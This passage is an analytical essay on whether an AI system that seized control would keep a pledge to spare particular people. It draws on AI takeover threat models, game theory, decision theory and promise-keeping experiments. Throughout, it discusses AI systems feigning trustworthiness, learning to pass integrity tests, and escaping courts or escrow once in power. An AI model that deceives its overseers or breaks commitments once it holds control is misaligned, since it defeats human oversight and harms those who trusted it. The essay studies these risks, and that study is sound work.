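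This reply makes a stronger case that the system's honour would be strange than that it would have none. The system with the warehouses might still keep its promise to Anna, as one more promise to collect, though it might follow only the letter of the promise and put her in a zoo. But human writing also contains many betrayals, and a model trained on it will have learned those too. It would therefore be unwise to be certain either that *v* is zero or that it is enough.

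### How little it would cost

Since *v* only has to reach *c*, even a faint concern for Anna would be enough if protecting her took almost no resources. Researchers have made this argument about humanity as a whole, and it looks even stronger for two people.

In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI system's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Most of what the AI would lose by sparing people would come from expanding its industry a little more slowly to keep the Earth habitable, and he thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year. People already give up a larger share of their resources for things they hardly care about. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano notes that people would spend far more than that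 to preserve the environment or respect gods they don't believe in.

He writes that when protecting people takes so little, "even tiny preferences one way or the other will dominate". He thinks it would be hard to be confident that an AI had no such preference, because minds tend to form preferences in messy ways and people would have been important early in its life.

Ryan Greenblatt develops the argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He also estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach. Leaving the Earth undamaged would take the largest share, keeping people alive in a shelter would take less, and storing them as computer simulations might take only about a trillionth.

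Protecting only Anna and her daughter would take far fewer resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the two of them need about 200, while the Sun gives off nearly 400 trillion trillion. They would also need food, air, medicine and preferably other people around them, but even a small town would need only a tiny fraction of the energy available to an agent that could use the whole output of a star.

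But if *v* is small, the agent will start with the form of protection that uses the fewest resources. If it would spend a trillionth of its resources on Anna but leaving her world intact would require a billionth, she might get the shelter or the simulation instead. The argument that protecting her takes few resources therefore supports the claim that she would survive much more strongly than the claim that she would live as she wants to.

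### Why cheap is not free

Yudkowsky replies to arguments of this kind in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault will not send you that much just because he can easily afford it. Yudkowsky says Arnault could spend the money, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Arnault would also run out of money before he had made three billion such payments.

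Commenters objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, around $100 million by one estimate. One added that people would be asking a superintelligence to leave them something they already have, which is more sympathetic than asking for a gift. These are fair criticisms of the example, but they don't affect Yudkowsky's main point, which in our model is that even a tiny *c* is larger than a *v* of zero.

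If Anyone Builds It's *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* gives more everyday examples. You could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you almost certainly don't. Few people put out sugar for the nearest anthill. Keeping eight billion people alive would take about 800 gigawatts, and Yudkowsky and Soares say a superintelligence would supply that power only if it preferred this to every other use. So *v* has to exceed the value of the best alternative use, and an agent that cares slightly about Anna might still find something it would rather do.

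Christiano and Greenblatt agree that an agent with no concern for people and no outside incentive to spare them would probably let them die, so the disagreement is about how likely a little concern is. Greenblatt guesses about an 85% chance of a small motive to keep people alive, either because the AI systems care or because someone else would reward them. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would fail anyway, for example because the AI systems are impatient or are competing in an industrial race. This leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. A reader replying to his notes put the chance that AI systems would care "even a little bit" at no more than 10–15%. Careful people who start from similar arguments apparently differ this much because they have so little evidence.

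Soares also questions whether an AI's concern would be for actual human beings. In his replies to Christiano, he calls it moderately likely that an AI system would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expects it to make an improved imitation of humanity, much as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to suit their own taste, and that would do nothing for Anna. Even an agent that wanted real human beings to survive might be satisfied with 10,000 of them. If it chose them at random from eight billion, Anna's chance of being included would be one in 800,000.

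A pledge could make a difference here. Arnault has no reason to pick out one $77 request from billions of others, but he would have one if he had promised you the money and cared about keeping his promises. Similarly, an agent that cared even slightly about keeping its word would have a reason to pick out Anna, but without that it would have no more reason to save her than to keep forty-one stones.

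### When protection is expensive

An agent may lose little by sparing people once it is securely in control, but much more while it is still fighting for control. Christiano thinks the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover is a conflict between powerful AI systems, where moving a few days faster could win one of them a much larger share of everything. Greenblatt warns that a small motive to keep people alive would do little to prevent deaths in the takeover itself. He guesses that the takeover would kill about a quarter of people if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks people would fight back, and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

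Two people are easier to save than eight billion, but saving them could still be risky for the agent while it is trying to take control. If the agent planned to release a disease and warned Anna to stay indoors, she might tell her sister, who might tell the police. The warning would take almost no energy to send, but it could ruin the agent's chance of control. A pledge about what the agent will do once it has control may therefore not protect Anna in the week before.

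### Rewards from outside

An agent might also expect someone other than Anna to reward it for treating her well. Christiano mentions the strange possibility that people somewhere else build simulations of AI systems that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, then give resources to those that behave kindly. A system that suspected it was in such a simulation would no longer be sure that it had control. Suppose it thinks the chance of this is one in a million, and that the reward would be worth a thousandth of everything it could otherwise have. The expected reward is then a billionth of that total, which is as much as Christiano or Greenblatt thinks it would have to give up to spare everyone.

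Greenblatt adds that the system might later meet aliens who would pay it for having kept people alive. Soares also finds a deal with aliens plausible, but he imagines the system storing people's brain states and selling them, perhaps to aliens who keep a zoo. He has much less patience with abstract arguments that AI systems would cooperate with distant civilisations they can never contact, and says one such argument has always seemed like mumbo-jumbo to him.

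These ideas are less silly than they sound, because the stakes are so lopsided that even a small doubt could matter. But the agent would have to take them seriously and guess correctly what the unseen judge wanted, and a judge who rewarded it for preserving humanity might not care whether Anna survived.

### A ruler that needs its subjects

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson disputes the assumption that people would have nothing to offer. He considers a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight but wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. In his model the government can't punish the superintelligence and people can't escape to a rival one, yet it may still leave them enough to live on. His argument draws on the economist Mancur Olson's account of why a settled dictator takes less from his subjects than a passing bandit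 would.

The superintelligence can steal everything at once and get *S*. People would then have little reason to produce more, so it would get only *s* in each later period. Or it can tax them and get *T* in every period, where *T* is less than *S* but more than *s*. Taxing is the better choice if

*T* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*)

which simplifies to

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

This is the same condition as the brother's. The cost *c* of restraint is *S* − *T*, the loot it gives up today, and the benefit *b* is *T* − *s*, the extra it collects in each later period. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the condition holds when *δ* is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be this patient because it has no natural lifespan.

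He then considers a harsher case, in which the superintelligence will deal with people only once. People can respond by producing no more than they need to survive, which leaves little worth stealing. If the superintelligence wants more zinc and is patient enough, it has to pay in advance. Thompson takes this idea from a study of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. He concludes that full-scale plunder happens only if people can't punish the superintelligence or leave, and it is too impatient to wait.

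The weak point is *s*. Thompson assumes that the superintelligence gets less after ruining people than it would have got by taxing them. In a footnote he defends the value of human labour with the economic principle of comparative advantage: even if the superintelligence were better at everything, it might leave zinc to people and use its computing power for harder work. Yudkowsky replies that comparative advantage didn't save horses when cars arrived, because a horse's work isn't always worth the hay it needs to live. Soares adds that a capable enough system could take people apart and build better trading partners from the same atoms.

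If machines on the same land would produce 60 a period for the superintelligence, instead of the 40 it could collect from people, then in Thompson's formula *s* is 60 and *b* is −20, so the superintelligence loses by being gentle in every later period. The more it cares about the future, the more reason it has to replace people. The incentive to be gentle offers people some protection while their work is still valuable, and that may be a dangerous period worth getting through, but the incentive disappears once machines can do everything more cheaply.

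### Useful people and named people

Even if human work stays valuable, Thompson's argument gives an agent reason to protect people only as a source of output. His model treats humanity as a single producer of zinc. He also applies the model to slavery, suggesting that a patient owner would give people food, healthcare and education if that increased what it could extract from them over time. This gives the owner a reason to look after people as a group, but not to keep a promise to any particular person.

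Suppose Anna is forty, produces 30 a year and needs 20 to live. The ruler gains 10 a year from her, so it has reason to keep her healthy. At eighty she produces nothing and needs 25. The ruler now loses 25 a year by keeping her, so her output gives it no reason to continue supporting her. If she had a stroke at forty-five, it would have reason to abandon her much sooner. Her daughter has a working life ahead of her, so she is safer for now, provided the ruler is patient enough to wait for her to grow up. Anna couldn't improve her position by threatening to produce only enough for her own subsistence, because that threat matters only when millions of people make it together.

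Other people might give the ruler a reason to protect Anna. If her neighbours saw it abandon her after her stroke, they might expect the same treatment and work less. Thompson points out that rulers have sometimes accepted limits on their own power to encourage their subjects to invest. Similarly, a ruler known to look after people who can no longer work might get more work from those who still can. Keeping its pledge to Anna could then be worth more than the 25 a year it spends on her. But the ruler would have this reason only if it needed the neighbours' work and couldn't hide from them how it treated her.

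## Checking whether the promise binds, and whether anyone can tell

An agent in control may no longer need Anna or anyone else who might care how it treats her. It could still protect her if it had bound itself to do so earlier, much as people bind themselves with alarm clocks, mortgages and wedding vows, but this assumes that an agent can bind its later self. To decide whether to trust it, Anna must also be able to tell an agent that has bound itself from one that only says it has.

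### A million dollars for an intention

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, shows how hard it can be to bind yourself just by intending something. A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which you have no doubt works, will check whether you do. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your account hours before the time to drink.

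Once the billionaire has paid, drinking the toxin will only make you ill, so you will have no reason to drink it, and you know this in advance. If you plan to change your mind after midnight, you don't really intend to drink, and the scanner will detect that. Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. People can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them, and the same is true of beliefs.

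A system that wants Anna to give it control may be in the same position. If she would trust only a system that intends to protect her, it has an excellent reason to form that intention now, but it may have no reason to protect her later. On Kavka's view, a system that foresees this can't form the intention, however much it wants to. He makes an exception for "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Such people could collect the million, and a system like them could sincerely promise to protect Anna.

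Philosophers still disagree about what stops everyone else from forming the intention. According to Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, they dispute which limits on forming intentions the puzzle reveals, and whether those limits are on what is possible or what is rational. If forming the intention is irrational but possible, a slightly irrational system could do it, and Anna would be safer with that system than with a perfectly rational one.

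The puzzle arises even if the scanner is imperfect. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, gives an example in which the scanner accepts 90% of true statements and 20% of lies, and a day's illness is as bad as losing $100,000. Someone who really intends to drink can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 − $100,000, or $800,000. Someone who only pretends can expect 0.2 × $1,000,000, or $200,000. Wapner agrees with Kavka that a rational person can't form the real intention, despite its higher expected value. That person has to lie and hope the scanner makes a mistake, and will probably end up with nothing. A person who wrongly believed that drinking on Thursday could affect Wednesday's payment would do much better.

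### A lift out of the desert

*Reasons and Persons*, the source of Parfit's Russian nobleman, also has a case that is closer to a pledge. Your car breaks down in a desert, and you stop the only other driver. You offer a large reward for a lift home, but you can't pay until you get there. Once you are home, paying will gain you nothing, so if you always do what is best for yourself, you won't pay. You know this, so any promise to pay would be a lie, and because you can't lie convincingly, the driver leaves you there.

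*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, by Academian and Heighn, reproduces the version AI researchers usually discuss. The driver is the psychologist Paul Ekman, who is extremely good at reading faces, and both he and the hitchhiker are perfectly selfish. The hitchhiker's problem is again that the benefit comes before the payment.

An AI system that asks for control in return for protection is like the hitchhiker, and Anna is like the driver. Most people think the hitchhiker owes the driver the money, whereas few think anyone owes the billionaire a day of illness. But the selfish hitchhiker isn't moved by what he owes. Anna also lacks Paul Ekman's skill at reading faces, and the AI has no face to read.

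### Ropes, resolve and policies

One answer is to change the later situation so that the agent no longer gains by breaking the promise. In Kavka's story, your son suggests arranging for all your assets to go to your least favourite political party, or for a hitman to kill you, if you don't drink. The billionaire's contract rules out such devices, but people often use milder ones. The economist Robert Strotz discussed them in the 1950s, using the example of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Strotz thought that someone who can't bind himself should choose the best plan that he will follow. By that advice, an honest agent shouldn't make a pledge it expects to break.

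Another economist, Thomas Schelling, described a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises to say nothing, but will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to some shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked. This works because the freed victim still has to live among people who could punish or shun him, which an AI system in control would not have to do.

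A device can bind an agent in control only if the agent can't switch it off. Wapner mentions the doomsday machine, an idea from the physicist Herman Kahn, which would respond automatically to a nuclear attack. A similar machine could be built to destroy whatever the agent valued if Anna came to harm. But people would have to build it well enough to resist an agent far more capable than they are, and they would then have to live near a dangerous machine.

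The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that a rational agent could sometimes manage without devices. His *resolute* agent adopts a plan because the whole plan is better than the alternative, then carries it out even when it would rather stop. It drinks the toxin, so it gains a million dollars and is ill for a day. The philosopher David Gauthier gave a related answer, and Mele (1996) criticises both in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*. The difficulty is that by the afternoon the money is already in the bank, whether or not the agent drinks.

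A resolute agent would protect Anna because its pledge was part of the plan that brought it control. But if the agent later learns that the company never asked Anna and would have handed over control anyway, it has no reason left to be resolute about the pledge, because the pledge gained it nothing.

Michael Bratman's planning theory gives a pledge less support than McClennen's. Bratman treats intentions as parts of larger plans, which are useful only if people don't keep reopening them. Someone who planned to stop at one glass of wine has some reason to stop even when a second looks attractive, and would regret the second in the morning. But nobody with a million dollars in the bank would regret pouring the toxin away, so Bratman doesn't think it is rational to drink it. On this view, an agent that still cares about Anna has reason to keep its pledge through a passing temptation, but one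 that has stopped caring has no reason to keep it, because it wouldn't regret breaking it.

Some decision theorists think an agent should choose by policy. Yudkowsky and Soares developed *functional decision theory*, in which an agent asks what would happen if its way of deciding gave a certain answer, both when the agent acts and when somebody predicts what it will do. In Wei Dai's earlier *updateless decision theory*, the agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. If the hitchhiker's way of deciding leads to not paying, Ekman sees this and drives away. An agent that follows either theory therefore pays, even though it is safely in town. For the same reason, it drinks the toxin if the scanner is reliable enough.

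Such an agent can keep its promise without an external constraint or a sense of honour, but only if somebody's earlier decision depended on a good prediction of what it would do. If Anna would have believed any system that said the right words, her decision didn't depend on the agent's policy, and the agent has no reason of this kind to protect her. The same agent could still be perfectly reliable towards Ekman, if Ekman's decision did depend on such a prediction.

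### When it pays to be a keeper

How good at prediction does Anna have to be? Call an agent a *keeper* if it would honour its pledge once in control and a *breaker* if it wouldn't. Suppose that people grant control to keepers with probability *p* and to breakers with probability *q*. Control is worth *V* to the agent, and protecting the named people costs it *c*. A keeper can expect *p*(*V* − *c*) and a breaker *qV*, so it pays to be a keeper if

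*p*(*V* − *c*) > *qV*

Dividing both sides by *pV* and rearranging gives

*c*/*V* < 1 − *q*/*p*

The left side is the share of the prize that the agent spends on protection. The right side measures how much harder it is for a breaker to get control than for a keeper.

| *V* | *c* | *p* | *q* | A keeper expects | A breaker expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 49.5 | 49 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 25 | 49 |
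| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 49.5 | 50 |

With *p* at 0.50 and *q* at 0.49, keeping the promise is worthwhile as long as protection takes less than 2% of the prize. If *p* and *q* are equal, the keeper is worse off by *pc*, so keeping the promise is never worthwhile, however little protection takes. A good detector raises the limit considerably. With Wapner's figures, where *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, keeping the promise would be worthwhile if protection took up to 78% of the prize.

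Protecting two people might take a tiny share of what an agent in control would have. An agent could then gain by being a keeper even if people were only very slightly better than chance at spotting breakers. This seems only partly encouraging for Anna, because a detector that weak does almost nothing to keep breakers out. If a hundred keepers and a hundred breakers apply, with *p* at 0.50 and *q* at 0.49, people give control to 50 keepers and 49 breakers.

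Anna would therefore gain mainly if agents responded to the incentive by becoming keepers. An agent can do that only if it can change its own disposition, has a rough idea of *p* and *q*, and makes the change before people examine it. If training has already fixed its disposition, the incentive comes too late to change it.

Gauthier made a similar argument about people in *Morals by Agreement*. He thought that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can't see their intentions clearly but can judge them better than chance. People who can be trusted to cooperate get into agreements that exclude people who can't. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises the argument as saying that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards others who have the same disposition, and then to act on it. Gauthier's cooperators can lose out to a cheat they misjudge, so they also need to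 judge others well. The pledger in our model doesn't have this problem, because Anna acts first and takes all the risk.

Parfit (2001) points out that it would be better still to seem trustworthy while looking after one's own interests. In our terms, a breaker who passes for a keeper gets *pV*, which is more than anyone else gets. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent for this, because they sometimes couldn't hide their intentions while negotiating. That is plausible for people, who blush and hesitate. An AI system's developers can copy and inspect every number in it, which in one way makes it much more open than a person, but they don't know what most of the numbers mean. A system that has learned which tests people use may also learn to pass them, and the better it gets at pretending, the closer *q* comes to *p*.

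The condition also applies only to the choice of a disposition, before people decide whom to trust. Once the agent has control, it already has *V* and is choosing between *V* − *c* and *V*, as in the last step of the two-step game. Gauthier holds that if it was rational to become trustworthy, it is rational to keep the promise even at a loss. Parfit disagrees because he thinks it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally later. Whoever is right, Anna needs to know whether the agent will still have the disposition when it has a reason to get rid of it.

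### Programs that cooperate by proof

Computer programs could in principle read each other much better than people can. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each decide whether to inform on the other. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use on the website of If Anyone Builds It, both serve two years if both stay silent and three if both inform. If only one informs, he serves one year and the other serves four. Informing shortens a prisoner's own sentence by a year whatever the other does, but if both inform, each serves a year longer than if both had stayed silent.

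Now suppose that each player sends a program to choose for him, and that each program can read the other's code first. One simple program cooperates (stays silent) if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects (informs). Two copies of it will cooperate, and neither player can gain by sending a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. Game theorists call such a pair a *program equilibrium*. This one is fragile, because an extra space in one program's code would make both defect.

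The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, analysed a more robust program called FairBot. It cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, so a program that would defect can't exploit it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's.

They cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that for any statement *S* in a suitable formal system, if the system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. Let *S* be "both FairBots cooperate". If there were a proof of *S*, each FairBot could find it. The proof would show that the other cooperates, so each would cooperate too, which would make *S* true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *S*. Both FairBots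 then find a proof and cooperate, even if they were written in different programming languages.

A related program, PrudentBot, cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, but defects against some that can be exploited, such as a program that always cooperates. Anna would be in that program's position if she were willing to give control to any system that promised to be kind. A system like PrudentBot might break its promise to her, even if it would keep the same promise to a more careful person.

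### Why Anna can't do what FairBot does

Yudkowsky and Soares think that two superintelligences could make binding deals somewhat as FairBots do, but that people couldn't take part. They imagine a laboratory whose AI system could become superintelligent, and a reckless rival two months from building another system that would destroy both humanity and the first system. The laboratory and its system have every reason to make a deal, and the system might even manage to bind itself. But the people couldn't tell whether it had bound itself, was lying, or was wrong about what it would want once it was far more intelligent. The deal therefore fails even when the system would keep its promise.

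Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. If you can't tell them apart, you should buy only if more than 80% of such cars work. If 70% work, a car is worth $7,000 to you on average, so you refuse, and honest salesmen lose sales too. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a clever salesman will notice that you know nothing about cars and bring out the broken ones, though he might be honest with a mechanic. They suspect that a real AI system would likewise keep deals only with those who can tell whether it will keep them.

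The system could offer people tools for reading it, but they would still have to know whether the tools worked. A weak system might be wrong about its own future, and a strong one might be able to fool them. A system clever enough to design robust safeguards could also design them to be easy to get round later. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect mathematics to solve the problem either. They know of no theorem that anyone could prove about an AI system in an unpredictable world that would also imply the system will be good for everyone.

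Yudkowsky and Soares argue convincingly that people couldn't prove a promise reliable. But an agent can benefit from keeping its promise even when people have much weaker evidence than proof. Someone who can't take an engine apart can still notice oil under the car, and Lindsey's experiments with injected thoughts show that researchers can already connect a little of a model's internal activity with what it says. It is harder for Anna to judge what the system will become. A sign of honesty in today's system helps only if the honesty survives the system's growth, and it helps less if the system knows what she is looking for. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion is therefore strongest for a system that is already more capable than the people examining it, and weaker for one at about human level, especially if it doesn't know that anyone is examining it.

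### Could an AI system simply be honourable?

In the post *Honorable AI* (December 24, 2025), Kaarel proposes looking for such a system. People would find or make an AI at about human level that keeps its promises even in extreme situations, then offer it a deal. The AI would promise to stop all attempts to build artificial general intelligence for a thousand years while disturbing human life as little as possible, and in return it could have half the universe. If it agreed, people would let it become more capable and act in the world. This promise covers much more than looking after Anna and her daughter, but it would have to survive a similar gain in power.

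Kaarel describes one way an agent could be this honourable. It never lies, and it never deliberately confuses itself so that it can say something false later. It can also make itself into an agent that will do a certain thing, and can tell whether it has succeeded. When people ask for the promise, it has to answer truthfully. It prefers the deal to no deal, so it makes itself into an agent that will keep the deal, and then says yes.

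This agent could earn Kavka's million, since it can do what Kavka says most people can't. In a later exchange, Kaarel suggests how, by comparing one kind of commitment to becoming a circus artist or taking over a family business. A person who does either comes to care about the work, as well as intending to turn up each morning. An agent that came to care about keeping its word to Anna would have a reason to protect her after it had gained control, and wouldn't have to act against its own reasons to do so.

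Kaarel accepts that dishonourable systems will also say yes, but thinks this objection misses what the promise is for. Most honourable agents wouldn't be nearly as good to people if they hadn't promised anything. The promise gives them a reason to treat people well, even if it doesn't help anyone find out which agents are honourable.

To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose that 30 out of 100 systems are honourable. An honourable system protects Anna 90% of the time if it has promised to and 5% of the time if it hasn't, while any other system protects her 5% of the time either way. If nobody asks for a promise, about 5 of the 100 will protect her. If all 100 are asked and promise, about 30 will (27 honourable systems and 3 or 4 others). Anna learns nothing from the answer, since every system says yes, but asking makes her about six times as likely to be protected.

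This depends on honourable systems being reasonably common. Kaarel imagines evolution running on many planets and picks a random creature at about human level from one of them. At least one planet in a hundred might produce creatures as honourable as humans, and at least a hundred people alive today, or roughly one in a hundred million, might be honourable enough for the plan. Multiplying these gives a chance of at least one in ten billion. Kaarel thinks this is still far higher than the chance of such a creature sharing human values or willingly accepting correction. One commenter puts the honourable share between one in a thousand and one in ten million, because many species might be better than humans at seeing into each other's minds. These guesses about imaginary planets are weak evidence about language models, which learn from human writing.

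If honourable systems are rare, a selection test must pass very few dishonourable ones. Suppose one system in ten billion is honourable, and the test always recognises it but wrongly passes one dishonourable system in a million. About ten thousand dishonourable systems would then pass for every honourable one. Kaarel says the plan starts to work only when the test passes more honourable systems than dishonourable ones. Selection becomes much harder if the systems suspect that someone is looking for honourable candidates, because the dishonourable ones then have a reason to pretend.

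### Doubts about the plan

In a comment, Kaarel calls the plan silly, though still the best answer they know of. Kaarel thinks most people who are honourable in ordinary life probably wouldn't be honourable towards strange aliens, and humans would be strange aliens to the AI. Kaarel also expects that training systems to do well on tests of integrity would overwhelmingly produce ones that only looked honourable, and doesn't think Anthropic could come close to carrying out the plan while racing other companies. Asked who could make such a promise to aliens and keep it, Kaarel can't name anyone with more than 90% confidence, and doubts they could make the promise themselves without at least a year of preparation.

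The most serious objections come from a commenter called TsviBT, who suspects that honesty towards everyone is natural only for minds with quite limited abilities. A more capable mind would do better to be honest only with those who can tell whether it is lying. TsviBT also thinks that some promises ought to be broken. If aliens that eat their own babies ask for your help, perhaps you should trick them if you can, and perhaps you should later break your promise to them even if you meant it when you made it. An AI system might come to see people that way, for instance because of how they treat animals, and break its promise to them for moral reasons.

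Kaarel replies that honour could fade in two ways as a mind grows. The agent might stop being honest in new deals with those who can't read it, or it might break deals it has already made. Anna would be safe in the first case, because she already has a deal. TsviBT thinks the second is also quite likely.

TsviBT also points out that the hitchhiker needs a driver who is very good at predicting him, while people are bad at predicting aliens. Kaarel answers with a version of the story in which Ekman drives through a desert where many travellers are stranded, with room for only one. He uses a directional microphone to listen from a distance as they talk to themselves about what they would do if rescued, and he drives past anyone he isn't sure about. Being this choosy lowers *p*, but that doesn't matter to the incentive, which depends only on the ratio of *q* to *p*. However, the driver needs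 plenty of time and plenty of travellers to choose from, which a company racing its rivals won't have.

Another commenter doubts that an essay about promises, even a sincere one, shows what its writer would do, but proposes a test that AI systems could take more easily than people. Testers would check that a system acts honourably in ordinary situations, says and believes that it would also do so in strange ones, and can give a reason why it should. They would then take other traits about which the system makes similar claims and check whether it behaves in strange situations as it said it would. Testers can repeat this thousands of times by running a fresh copy of the system each time, whereas a person would remember the earlier tests. The results would be much better evidence than the promise alone, but the testers can't actually give the system control, and a capable system may know that.

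### Contracts, escrow and a record of honesty

If people can't read an agent well enough, they can try to give it outside reasons to keep its word. Most proposals, though, concern promises people make to reward an AI system for cooperating. The system then has Anna's problem, because people could accept its help and refuse to pay. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Another option is *escrow*, in which an independent party holds the payment until the system has done its part.

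People can also build a record of keeping their word. The researcher Lukas Finnveden has suggested that developers reserve a special phrase for true statements to models. But according to Yudkowsky and Soares, some users in mid-2024 promised ChatGPT $2,000 without meaning to pay, which sometimes got them more thorough answers. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is wrong, even though they doubt that ChatGPT is sentient. It is also bad policy, since later models may read about it and conclude that promises between people and machines mean nothing.

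The same arrangements could support an agent's pledge to Anna. Suppose a court would catch a broken pledge with probability *k* and impose a penalty worth *F*. Even an agent that cares nothing for Anna has reason to protect her if *kF* is at least *c*. With *k* at 0.8 and *F* at 50, it would protect her at any cost up to 40. Or the agent could place a deposit *D* in escrow, to be paid to Anna if it broke the pledge. If *s* is the chance that the agent could seize the deposit anyway, it has reason to keep the pledge as long as (1 − *s*)*D* is at least *c*. With a deposit of 100 and a *c* of 1, that condition holds as long as *s* is no more than 99%.

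An agent in control is past that point. It can ignore the court, so *F* falls to zero, and empty the escrow account, so *s* rises to one. Anna may still learn something about the agent's character from its record of honesty, but fear of losing that record won't restrain an agent that no longer needs anyone's trust.

Outside enforcement could last longer if several AI systems had similar power and each could punish the others, but then none of them would have control. Yudkowsky and Soares mention another possibility, in which two superintelligences jointly build a third that they both trust, then give it power in small steps until it can enforce their deal. Anna could ask them to write her protection into the deal, but she would then depend on a third machine that she understood no better than the other two.

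The agent could also give Anna something before it gains control, such as a cure for her illness that her doctors can learn to make. She would benefit from this whatever the agent did later. But the gift is much weaker as proof of good faith, because breakers want control at least as much as keepers do. If a gift raised a breaker's chance of control from *q* to *p*, the breaker would give up to (*p* − *q*)*V*. A keeper that doesn't care about Anna would give slightly less, up to (*p* − *q*)(*V* − *c*). A keeper that does care about her might give more, since it also values what she receives. But to give more than any breaker would, it might have to give up a large fraction of what control is worth, and no AI system owns that much before it has control.

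## Checking the record of promises kept and broken

If an agent can't prove in advance that it has bound itself, Anna can still ask how often promisers have kept their word when they stood to gain by breaking it. Economists have studied this with small sums of money, historians have recorded what became of people rulers promised to protect, and computer scientists have begun to test language models.

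### Promises between strangers

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had students in California play a game much like Anna's decision about control. The first player could take a safe $5 for each of them or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die, which paid the first player $12 unless it came up 1. A first player who got nothing couldn't tell whether the second had cheated them or rolled a 1. Each anonymous pair played only once, so a first player who was cheated couldn't retaliate.

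Without any communication, 44% of the second players chose to roll, and 67% did when they could first send their partner a written note, though players who cared only about money would never roll in either case. The notes also raised the share of first players who took the risk from 56% to 74%. When Charness and Dufwenberg raised the safe payment to $7, fewer second players rolled, but notes still increased the share from 25% to 49%. Across the two versions, 79% of the second players who had written a promise chose to roll, compared with 33% of those who had written something else or nothing. Notes from the first player to the second had no such effect.

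Charness and Dufwenberg think that promises work through guilt. Suppose the second player believes that their partner put the chance of a roll at *τ*. A roll is worth $10 to the partner on average (five sixths of $12), so the partner was expecting 10*τ* dollars, and cheating takes that away. If the second player's sensitivity to guilt is *g*, cheating is worth only

14 − 10*gτ*

and the player rolls if this is less than 10. Take a player with a *g* of 0.6. If they think their partner expected a roll with probability 0.5, cheating is worth 11 to them and they cheat. If a promise has raised that probability to 0.8, cheating is worth 9.2 and they roll. In the experiment, the players who rolled did think that their partners had expected it more.

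On this theory, a promise protects Anna only while the agent thinks she is counting on it. An agent in control could reduce its guilt by teaching her to expect less, and it would feel almost no guilt towards someone who had never believed its promise.

### Whose promise it is

*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separates the effect of a promise from the effect of the expectations it creates. In Jena, Germany, 192 students chatted in pairs by computer, and most of them promised to roll if they got the chance. The computer then picked one student from each pair to make the same choice as in California, in euros, and gave half of these choosers a new partner. The choosers knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier chat. The partners didn't know, so they had the same reason to expect a roll whether or not they had been switched. The table shows how often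 choosers rolled.

| | Same partner | New partner with a promise from someone else | New partner without a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser had promised to roll | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Chooser had not promised | 52% | 54% | 56% |

Choosers who had made a promise rolled 73% of the time for the person they had promised, but only 54% of the time for a partner who was relying on somebody else's promise. They thought both kinds of partner had about the same expectations, so guilt about disappointing people can't explain the difference. Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their own word.

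This is good news for Anna only if the agent that made the pledge is the one that gains control. A successor may know that Anna is relying on what the old system told her, but if it behaved like Vanberg's students, it would treat her no better than someone who had never received a promise. A system trained from its predecessor may have more in common with it than one student has with another, but we can't tell from the experiment whether that would help.

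*Trust and Promises over Time* lists several experiments in which promises and other non-binding messages considerably increased cooperation. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the California game under a double-blind procedure, which hides from the experimenters who made which choice. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones, so people evidently weren't rolling just to look good to the experimenters.

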